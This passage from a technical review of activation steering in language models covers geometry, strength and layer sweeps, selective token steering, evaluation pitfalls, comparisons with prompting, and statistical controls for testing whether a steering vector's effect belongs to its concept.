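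In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied angle and norm separately in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers of the Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of the norm was typically about 10–15% of its mean. Gemma's norms varied much more, which Aparin and Gaintseva attribute to extra normalisation steps in its architecture. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the standard deviation at the last prompt token was 53% of the mean three-quarters of the way through the model.

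If activation norms have a mean of 100 and a variation of 12%, adding a perpendicular vector of length 20 rotates activations with norms one standard deviation below and above the mean by 12.8 and 10.1 degrees. With a variation of 53%, the rotations are 23 and 7.4 degrees. A single coefficient therefore gives a fairly uniform rotation in Llama and Qwen but not in Gemma. The rotation is also not uniform when the first token of a prompt is included. Aparin and Gaintseva found a variation of 479% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when they pooled all prompt positions, compared with 11% among generated tokens.

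They then trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Rescaling activations to length 1 made almost no difference to accuracy, so at least for these concepts, the information is in the activation's direction. For sentiment in film-review sentences, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 92.5% accuracy with the original activations and 92.4% with rescaled ones. A probe that received only the norm reached 53.4%, close to chance.

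To steer by angle, one can choose a target cosine γ between the steered activation and a steering vector of norm 1. For an activation with norm r and a current cosine a, the required strength is

c = r(γ√(1 − a²) / √(1 − γ²) − a)

With r = 100 and γ = 0.7, a token at right angles to the vector needs a strength of 98, and one that already has a cosine of 0.3 needs 64. Adding the vector to the token at right angles raises its norm to 140. Spherical steering produces the same direction but keeps the norm at 100, which shrinks the part of the activation at right angles to the vector from 100 to 71.

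At high γ, preserving the norm did more damage than letting it grow. Aparin and Gaintseva measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model assigns to each actual next token, so higher perplexity means worse predictions. At γ = 0.7, letting the norm grow to 1.2 times its original value reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with preserving it, while scores for the target behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

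Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. A simpler explanation comes from normalisation, which makes the next block's input the same at either norm. The extra length can therefore matter only by reducing the relative weight of what later blocks add. If strong steering makes those additions worse, a longer activation limits the damage. Neither explanation easily accounts for their finding that, with one fixed strength for all tokens, restoring the original norm hardly changed perplexity. They also steered at only one layer per model. The largest scaling they tried was 1.2, so the best value could be higher.

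### Sweeping strengths and layers

Increasing the steering strength doesn't always make a desired word more likely. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved this for a simplified model and found the same pattern in eleven language models. In the simplified model, each unit of strength adds a fixed amount to a token's logit, and this gain differs between tokens. A token's probability rises as long as its gain is greater than the average gain, weighted by the current probabilities. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with large gains, which raises the average until it exceeds most other tokens' gains. For example, if a vector for weddings adds 2 per unit of strength to the logit of "wedding", 1 to "party" and nothing to "meeting", then "party" becomes less likely once the average gain exceeds 1.

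| Strength | "wedding" | "party" | "meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

"Party" also suits the topic, but its probability rises and then falls as the strength increases. At higher strengths, nearly all the probability goes to "wedding", and a model that predicts one word everywhere writes repetitive text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore expect a range of intermediate strengths to be useful. This range varies from prompt to prompt because the peaks in probability depend on the context.

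The best layer also has to be found by experiment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried steering at every layer of two models instructed to be dishonest or dismissive. Steering towards honesty or compassion worked best at layers 26 and 29 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but at layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. The best layer can also depend on the behaviour. For Qwen3-14B, Luo and colleagues chose layer 20 for a vector that made the model continue in French and layer 28 for one that reduced toxicity. They chose each layer by how well the contrastive pairs agreed with each other, before testing any steered behaviour.

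A practical procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the examples into three groups, for building the vector, choosing the settings and the final test.
2. Try every few layers, mostly in the middle of the model, with several strengths at each. Use a fraction of the layer's median norm or a KL budget as the unit, since a fixed length turns late activations less and can make late layers look ineffective.
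3. At the most promising layers, increase the strength until the text becomes repetitive or incoherent.
4. Search more finely below that point, and choose the setting with the strongest target behaviour among those that meet a minimum quality.
5. Fix the layer and strength, and run the test once.

Papers set different quality minimums in step 4. Herbster and colleagues require the steered model to keep at least 90% of the coherence score it had with a benign prompt and no steering. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) discards any setting at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds the strength at which each method reaches the same coherence, then compares how strongly the model expresses the trait under each method. This prevents a method from looking better just because its strength was set higher.

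Separate test data matters because a sweep tries many settings, such as 400 for 80 layers and five strengths. If all 400 were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the best would look about 9 points better than it really was. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real bias is usually smaller. Herbster and colleagues seem to have chosen their settings on the same test prompts they used to report single-turn scores, so those scores are probably somewhat optimistic. They reused the settings on MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, where adding a fixed push raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 77.1%.

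### Steering only some tokens

A strength that works for one answer can fail in a long conversation. The model keeps the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, so all the earlier steered tokens influence each new one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports results from 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, with all strengths chosen on the first turn. Under ordinary difference-of-means steering, the share of replies that were fluent and on topic fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in repetition loops. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71%.

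Herbster and colleagues tested whether it helps to steer only some tokens. They trained a linear classifier to separate honest from dishonest activations and used its direction as the steering vector. Their two selective methods steer only tokens whose component along this vector is below a threshold, which also comes from the classifier. One method sets the component of each of these tokens to the same target value. The other reflects the component across the threshold, so with a threshold of 4, a component of 1 becomes 7 and a component of 3.5 becomes 4.5. With a strength setting above 1, this second method moves the component past its mirror image.

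The table gives their results for Llama with steering at every position, including those in the prompt. The unsteered model scored 82.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion on the malicious prompts, and 93 and 81 on benign prompts.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
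| Fixed push to every token | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Move to a target value | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Reflect across the threshold | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

Reflection preserved the most knowledge but restored the least honesty and compassion, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. Two comparisons suggest that weaker steering isn't the whole explanation. Reflection scored 75.5% on MASK, close to the fixed push's 77.1%. In Qwen, it restored more compassion than the fixed push, 78 against 71, with equal coherence. Selecting which tokens to steer doesn't guarantee mild side effects. Under honesty steering, moving tokens to a target value lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, because many tokens in ordinary exam questions also fell below the honesty threshold.

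The selective methods did better in long conversations. All three methods maintained honesty over five turns and compassion over ten, but the fixed push caused the most repetition. Under compassion steering, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn with the fixed push, but stayed stable with reflection. Replies from the fixed push also became less coherent over the ten turns, while those from the selective methods did not.

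The choice between prompt and answer tokens also made a large difference. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that Llama generated, the fixed push restored honesty to 38 instead of 75. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instructions before the answer begins. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) finds that steering briefly at the start, sometimes at a single token, often kept much of the effect and preserved general abilities better than steering throughout. The first steered words may be enough to shape the rest of the answer, since they become part of its context.

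Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, instead fix the share of tokens that a method may steer and compare ways of choosing them. Their simpler rule steers the tokens least aligned with the target behaviour. Their second rule also uses a running average of how far recent tokens fell short of a target alignment. For example, if the basic chance of steering is 0.3, an isolated shortfall might raise it to 0.42 and a sustained one to 0.6. In two models and on three target behaviours, these rules changed behaviour more than other ways of choosing the same share of tokens, and preserved fluency best. The second rule had its largest advantage when that share was small. The same push can change the prediction much more at one token than at another, so steering equal numbers of tokens does not ensure an equal dose.

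## Testing whether the intended behaviour changed

Tests of a steering vector range from comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers, which takes the least effort, to having people read what the steered model writes, which takes the most. These tests can give different results for the same vector, so a claim about behaviour needs at least one test on text the steered model writes.

### Four readouts, from cheapest to most expensive

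The logit difference is the target answer's logit minus the other answer's. Measuring it takes one run of the model per question and no text generation. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so an increase of 0.69 doubles that ratio. It can detect effects too small to change the model's choice, but it doesn't account for the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose steering changes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.004 and 0.001. The logit difference rises from 0.69 to 1.39, although the model will now almost certainly write something else. This shift is visible in the total probability of the two answers, which falls from 60% to 0.5%.

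Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct or desired answer scores highest. It is easier to interpret but ignores the size of each change. With two options, raising the desired answer's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a miss into a success, but raising it from 0.51 to 0.99 leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy is also noisy. With 50 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

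An LLM judge scores the steered model's text, so it can measure behaviour that has no fixed answer options. A judge that scores only the target behaviour may give high marks to text that is off topic or barely coherent. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to score answers from 0 to 10. Claude used all eleven values, while Gemini tended to give the ones that the instructions described, so a 6 from one judge may not be equivalent to a 6 from another.

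Human ratings are slow to collect, which keeps samples small, and people also disagree. Gao and colleagues had two people rate 180 answers without knowing which came from a steered model. A third reader reviewed the 17 answers on which their scores differed by at least three points. The median of the three judges' scores correlated with the final human scores at 0.93, about as well as the two people's scores correlated with each other. But judges and people agreed on the direction of the steering effect in only 10 of 12 comparisons, and the rank correlation for refusal was 0.65. This level of agreement is adequate for measuring large effects, but measuring a change of a few tenths of a point requires more human ratings.

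### Fitting a dose-response slope

A test at one steering strength doesn't show whether the effect grows as the strength increases. The invented scores below are logit differences for four questions at five strengths.

| Invented scores | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.45 |
| Question 2 | −3.0 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
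| Question 3 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Question 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |
| Average | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The least-squares slope of scores y against strengths c is

slope = Σ(c − mean c)(y − mean y) / Σ(c − mean c)²

Because the strengths average zero, the calculation is just to multiply each score by its strength, add the results and divide by the sum of the squared strengths, 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. For the average scores, this gives (2 + 0.5 + 0 + 1.25 + 2.5) / 10 = 0.625, so each unit of strength raises the logit difference by about 0.63 on average.

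Steering moved the score for question 4 in the wrong direction, so a report should give both the average and the share of inputs with a negative slope, which is a quarter here. When the text is sampled, that share needs a baseline, because some answers score lower on a second attempt even without steering.

The standard error must be calculated from the variation between questions, because the claim is about untested questions. The four slopes have a standard deviation of 0.99, so the standard error is 0.99 / √4, or about 0.5. Treating the five averages as independent measurements would give 0.09 and make a doubtful effect look certain. If some questions are near-copies, a researcher should keep them together when estimating the error, as Gao and colleagues did by resampling whole groups of related questions.

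An effect can be nonlinear even when a straight line fits it well. Here the line accounts for 95% of the variation in the averages, but doubling the strength from 1 to 2 didn't increase the average. Between −1 and 1, the slope is 0.875. Because the slope depends on the range of strengths, it should be reported with that range, and comparing the slopes of two vectors requires a common unit such as the KL divergence.

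### A push towards a meaning or towards a letter

If the desired answer is always (C) when a researcher builds and tests a vector, a vector that only promotes the letter C gets a perfect score. Gao and colleagues distinguished promoting a letter from changing the intended behaviour by keeping the vector fixed and changing what the letters stood for. They used NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. On a boat, for example, cooking is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

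They built vectors for three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected) from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters in the test questions. If A now means "expected", a vector for "expected" should promote A, whereas a vector for the letter C should still promote C. The table gives the average change in the logit difference over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

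| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Change towards the original letter | Change towards the intended meaning | Pairs that moved towards the original letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 100% |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | 93.8% |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | 97.6% |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 96.9% |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 97.0% |
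| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 94.4% |

The two explanations predict the same score under the original letters, but under every other assignment the push followed the letter more than the meaning. Even the 2.18 is probably partly a letter effect, because taboo kept the letter A in that test.

Each letter still appeared in the same position on the page, so Gao and colleagues also shuffled the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the push depended more on the label than on the row. It weakened with unfamiliar labels. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers. Qwen was the only model in this larger test where the meaning had more influence than the label.

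The vectors came from activations at the last token before the answer, after the model had read the options. Recording them at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, removed 98% of the letter effect. But the effect on meaning remained close to zero, so the earlier position didn't produce a vector for the concept.

A better remedy was to build a vector under each of the six assignments of letters to labels and average them, so that every letter stood for every label equally often. The averaged vector's effect depended more on the labels' meaning than on the letters in three of the four models. Averaging reduced the gain on the original test from 4.62 to 1.26 but raised it from 2.85 to 3.91 when the answers were the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", so anyone relying on the original test alone would have kept the worse vector.

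Letter effects don't dominate on every dataset. On one that rates actions as bad, ok or good, the average push followed the meaning under all five reassignments. Gao and colleagues steered most models at an earlier layer for that dataset. On NormBank, the meaning also had more influence than the letter halfway through the network, so depth may explain part of the difference between the datasets.

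### Checking what the model writes

Gao and colleagues also applied the steering vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues to two Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vector raised the multiple-choice logit difference by 2.8 in the 7B model and 3.8 in the 13B model, which multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about 16 and 43. In written answers, the judges found no reliable increase in refusal in either model, even though the vector was applied at twice the strength. The sycophancy vector failed the multiple-choice test, but the judges' sycophancy scores for written answers rose by 1.1 points on average.

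After trying to switch off backdoors, Harabor and colleagues reported in November 2026 that multiple-choice benchmarks don't always show how much steering has harmed a model's writing. One reason is that a multiple-choice question usually needs only one prediction, so errors can't build up from token to token as they do in a written answer. A capability test should therefore include tasks with written solutions, such as mathematics problems or code, alongside exams like MMLU.

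In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) measured this damage in summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. Strengths above about 2 reduced quality in every model. The models first invented facts that suited the target, especially when steered for sentiment, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

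No single automatic measure catches all of this. Perplexity rises when text becomes strange, but it can fall when a model repeats itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Distinct-2 detects the repetition by dividing the number of different adjacent word pairs by the total number of pairs. "Very good very good very good" has five word pairs but only two different ones, so it scores 0.4. Overlap with a reference summary falls when the content drifts, but a legitimate change of style also lowers it. A fluent sentence with an invented fact can score well on all three measures, so somebody has to check the claims against the source.

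### Steering compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to steering is to ask the model for the behaviour. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the usual starting point for comparing the two. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, and tests two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each steering method gets 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

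For each concept, the model answers ten ordinary instructions with the vector applied. An LLM judge scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. Five of the instructions are used to choose among 14 vector strengths, and the other five to calculate the final score. For the prompting baseline, an LLM writes a prompt that asks for the concept.

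| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average of all four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained by gradient descent | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

ReFT-r1 learns one vector that both detects the concept and makes answers containing it more probable. It steered almost as well as prompting in the 2B model but not in the 9B model. A simpler vector, also trained by gradient descent, had an average steering score of only 0.026, so gradient descent alone isn't enough to steer well. Difference-of-means vectors had the best average detection score of all methods but steered poorly, so a vector that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it.

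AxBench probably understates what a well-made difference-of-means vector can do. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, while the Gemma model wrote those without it, in reply to separately sampled instructions. The average difference therefore includes the gap between the two models' writing styles, which matched pairs would have removed. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that the benchmark's concepts are often fine-grained, with no organisation by domain or level of detail, and that its prompts don't target specific concepts. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), AxBench checks for unwanted changes only through instruction following and fluency.

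Later results vary with the task and the size of the model. In the summarisation experiments, steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models, and the two were about equal in large ones. For Llama 1B on news articles, sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 rose from −0.08 with a neutral prompt to 0.27 with an encouraging one. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at 2. Quality starts to suffer around a strength of 2, whereas prompting hardly affected it. Prompting worked better for making summaries more complex. Combining the two methods gave the strongest control and, at moderate steering strengths, the best balance between control and quality.

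Trained methods have narrowed the gap with prompting by imitating prompts. *Steer Like the LLM* compares the activations for the same answer with and without a steering prompt, and finds that the prompt changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The method then learns one direction and a simple rule that sets the steering strength at each token from that token's activation. It trains on answers where the prompt worked, so it can in principle do better than the prompt. It compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and persona steering.

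In October 2026, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* still found that prompting scored highest on AxBench among the methods it compared. The paper's own method scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than difference of means on that benchmark, partly because it was tuned separately for each concept. It outperformed prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models.

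At the end of 2026, prompting is still the baseline that steering has to beat. A plain difference-of-means vector will usually do worse than prompting at making a model bring up an arbitrary topic. Trained vectors can match or exceed prompting on some tasks, and combining a vector with a prompt can work better than either alone. In both AxBench and the summarisation study, prompting improved more with model size than steering did, so comparisons on small models probably favour steering.

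### New prompts, tasks and models

A vector that works on held-out questions of the same kind may still fail on other tasks. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, vectors built from examples of a writing style could lose much of their effect when the model had to write summaries or emails in that style. Each trait also weakened as more vectors were combined, whichever common method was used to combine them. Geometry partly explains this. Four perpendicular vectors of length 10 add up to a vector of length 20, which may be too strong for coherent text, and scaling the sum back to 10 leaves only 5 for each trait.

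A method's success in one model is weak evidence that it will work in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three methods that had previously been tried on only a few models. One of them, DoLa, adjusts the output by contrasting the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B. But across all ten models, even with the best settings for each, accuracy rose in two, stayed the same in five and fell in three. Results for the other two methods, which insert vectors that summarise worked examples of a task, also varied widely across 36 models.

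*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a steering vector still works when conditions change and it is not readjusted. The researchers choose one strength per method on separate calibration data and keep it for three checks, which they call gates. The first tests whether steering produces the target behaviour on ordinary prompts, the second whether it preserves scores on general benchmarks, and the third whether control persists under role-play instructions, rewritten templates, translation or Base64 encoding. The benchmark covers six models, four methods and eight behaviours.

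Results varied between models even on ordinary prompts. For hallucination, difference-of-means steering raised accuracy on the steering objective from 58% to 84% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 72% to 88% in Gemma-7B, but left Llama-2-13B-Chat at 58%. Under a role-play instruction, the benchmark's main control score for the steered Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.78 to 0.67. The unsteered model had scored 0.59 on ordinary prompts, so if the role-play instruction did not change that baseline, the gain from steering shrank from 0.19 to 0.08. A stress test should therefore also run the unsteered model on the altered prompts.

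FaithSteer-BENCH has its own weaknesses. Ding and colleagues choose the strength that gives the most control, without limiting how much capability the model loses, so a method might fail the second gate when a slightly lower strength would pass. The control and capability tests are all multiple choice, so a method could pass all three gates and still make the model write badly. The accuracies for hallucination and refusal are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each behaviour was tested on about 50 questions, too few for small differences between methods to be reliable.

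### A minimum set of results

A report on a steering vector should contain at least these results:

1. The model, layer, token positions and strength with its unit, and how many settings the researcher tried.
2. Scores at every strength, including zero, with the slope, its range and a standard error based on the variation between inputs.
3. The share of inputs that moved the wrong way, next to the same share for random vectors of equal length.
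4. For multiple-choice tests, scores with reassigned answer labels and the total probability of the listed options.
5. Scores for written answers to new prompts, with the judge's instructions and its agreement with human ratings on a sample.
6. Fluency, repetition, relevance and factual accuracy for those same answers.
7. General capability at the chosen strength, including at least one task with written solutions.
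8. The same measurements for a carefully written prompt, and for the prompt and vector together.
9. Results under different wording and on a different task, with the strength unchanged and an unsteered run for each.

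## Testing whether the effect belongs to the concept

A vector built to make a model more honest can raise its honesty score for three reasons. It may represent honesty. It may represent something else that its examples had in common, such as an answer letter or the word "No". Or it may disrupt the model so much that the score would change regardless of the vector's direction. To tell these explanations apart, researchers repeat the experiment with comparison vectors that share some properties of the steering vector but not others.

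### Random directions

A random-direction control adds a random vector at the same layer and tokens as the steering vector. The researcher draws each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the steering vector's length. If the steering vector changes the behaviour more than nearly all random vectors do, its length alone doesn't explain its effect.

Random vectors can have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the score for the target category by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. Steering still worked relative to that vector, with changes of +23.7 and −17.8 points in the two intended directions at a strength of 16. But a single random vector doesn't show how much random vectors vary, so a control needs many.

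The main weakness of this control is that practically all random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, however many a researcher draws, so it can't show whether a vector pointing only partly the same way would work just as well. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Activations in Qwen3-14B have 5,120 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.014, and a cosine of 0.3 would be about 21 standard deviations from the average.

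Comparing a vector with random vectors also can't reveal that it represents the wrong thing. The vectors that Gao and colleagues found to promote answer letters easily beat random vectors as long as the letters kept their original meanings.

### SteerCheck's three comparisons

Luo and colleagues designed SteerCheck to include comparison vectors that are closer to the steering vector. In their main case, they added a difference-of-means vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and measured the change in the logit difference on 128 two-choice items. They gave every vector the same KL budget. They drew 320 vectors from each of three families:

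- Isotropic vectors are ordinary random directions.
- Subspace vectors are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomised vectors come from the same contrastive pairs as the steering vector. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether the difference keeps its sign or is reversed, and the results are then averaged.

The last two families are random vectors matched to the covariance of the activations, which test whether any typical direction would have the effect, and shuffled labels, which test whether the construction procedure alone would produce it (*What Would Falsify It?*, 2026).

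The steering vector raised the logit difference by 4.23 on average.

| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Vectors that beat 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | .01558 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

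The p-values follow from the counts. For each family,

p = (1 + number of vectors that did at least as well) / (1 + number of vectors)

The added 1s count the steering vector as one of the draws. Zero out of 320 gives 1/321, or .00312, and four out of 320 gives 5/321, or .01558. Holm's correction for multiple tests then multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, and raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. The first becomes 3/321, or .00935. The second, also 1/321 before correction, would become .00623, so it rises to .00935. The third stays at .01558.

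Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at .01 in advance, so the average effect passed the first two comparisons and narrowly failed the third. If two vectors had done better instead of four, the third value would have been 3/321, or .00935, which passes. With only 100 vectors per family, the smallest possible corrected value is 3/101, or .0297, so no steering vector could pass. At this threshold, three families need at least 300 vectors each.

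SteerCheck also requires a vector to do better than the comparison vectors on the items it affects worst. For the anti-sycophancy vector, the seventh-lowest change among the 128 items was −1.5, so at least seven items moved that far or further in the wrong direction. The vector failed this requirement against all three comparison families. Luo and colleagues hadn't established how large an advantage must be for this part of the test to detect it, so they treat the result as a failure to show specificity, not as evidence against it.

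### Why reversing signs preserves the direction

Tossing a coin to decide whether to reverse each pair's difference often leaves the concept in the vector. Suppose 100 pairs all have the same difference d. If 55 keep their sign and 45 are reversed, the average is 0.1d, which still points along d. Scaling it up to the common KL budget makes it identical to the steering vector. Similarly, in the three-pair example from the difference-of-means recipe, the differences were (4, 2), (4, 4) and (1, 6). Reversing the first gives a vector with a cosine of 0.87 with the original. For all eight sign patterns, the cosine has an absolute value of at least 0.6.

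Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of this cosine is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so adding more doesn't solve the problem. A was 0.61 for the anti-sycophancy vector, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from the Qwen family, the measured value ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

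This makes the comparison hardest to pass for steering vectors built from the most consistent pairs, even though such pairs usually make better steering vectors. If all the differences were identical, about half of the sign-randomised vectors would equal the steering vector after scaling, so the steering vector could never pass.

The p-value of .01558 is still valid under its assumption that either sign would be equally likely for each pair if the labels had no real connection to the activations. But the failure is weak evidence that the effect is unrelated to the concept, because the four vectors that beat the original had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. I would therefore report A and the distribution of cosines next to any p-value from this comparison, since both can be computed from the stored activations alone.

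Reversing signs also can't remove an artefact that all the pairs share. Luo and colleagues checked this assumption on a construction set in which every positive answer began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes". Reversing a pair swaps the concept and the opening word together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### How much of the effect needs the exact direction

Luo and colleagues also grouped all 960 comparison vectors by their cosine with the steering vector.

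| Average cosine with the steering vector | Effect, as a share of the steering vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 had almost three-quarters of the full effect. A larger effect than random directions therefore shows that the direction matters, but not that the effect is specific to this vector. General disruption is also a poor explanation, because it would probably push the score the same way for both signs, whereas reversing the steering vector changed the logit difference by −3.90. The table mixes three families of vectors that differ in more than their cosines, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

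*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), a larger study, found a similar ranking of the controls. It tested difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each of the 109 settings, which varied in direction and strength, was compared with 20 random vectors of equal length, 20 random vectors with equal KL divergence and 20 sign-randomised vectors. On average, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, while all three controls had average effects close to zero. The steering vector's effect was above the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length vectors in 96% of settings, of the equal-KL vectors in 84%, and of the sign-randomised vectors in 73%, though only 53% in Llama 3.1.

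Retained alignment would explain why sign-randomised vectors were the hardest to beat even though their average effect was near zero. Some point along the steering vector and others against it, so their effects cancel on average, but a few are still large. The percentages are only descriptive, as Raj notes, because 20 vectors are too few to estimate a 97.5th percentile well.

### Vectors that passed

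If no vector could pass SteerCheck, failing it would mean little. Luo and colleagues therefore tested vectors that had the obvious effect of making a model continue English text in French. They used 512 items and 999 comparison vectors per family. The French vectors passed every requirement in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Vectors for reducing toxicity passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

This experiment used a different sign-randomised family, in which every block of 16 signs had exactly eight positive and eight negative. This balance cancels whatever all the differences have in common, which probably made the comparison easier than the one the anti-sycophancy vector failed. The passes also no longer held in a sensitivity analysis that allowed the odds of the two signs to differ slightly from even, by a factor of 1.10. They show that the test can be passed, but not how often a vector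 that really represents its concept would pass.

### Changing the task instead of the vector

Keeping the same vector and changing the questions makes some artefacts easier to find. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on questions about whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered that the statement follows, so it got every contradiction wrong. Adding a steering vector only on the contradiction questions raised accuracy on them to 100%.

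Yuan and Vlachos's vector mainly promoted the label "contradiction" rather than repairing the model's reasoning. When they applied it to questions that the model already answered correctly, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called valid conclusions contradictions. The examples used to build the vector differed in the label the model wrote as well as in whether the answer was right. Adding a constant directly to the logit for "contradiction" had much the same effect on other reasoning tests. A check on unrelated tasks would have missed the problem, because "contradiction" isn't a possible answer there.

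An anti-sycophancy vector needs a similar test, since it might make a model more truthful or just more likely to disagree. For each of 64 facts, Luo and colleagues wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They scored two models in two ways. All four scores improved when the user was wrong, but only one was preserved when the user was right. In the other three cases, the vector seems to have made the model more likely to disagree whether the user was right or wrong.

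Human ratings of short written answers gave different results from the automatic scores. DeepSeek had looked contrary on the automatic scores, but the three raters found that steering raised the share of correct facts in its answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 when the user was right. Qwen, the only model with a good pair of automatic scores, hardly improved, with changes of 1.6 and 0 points.

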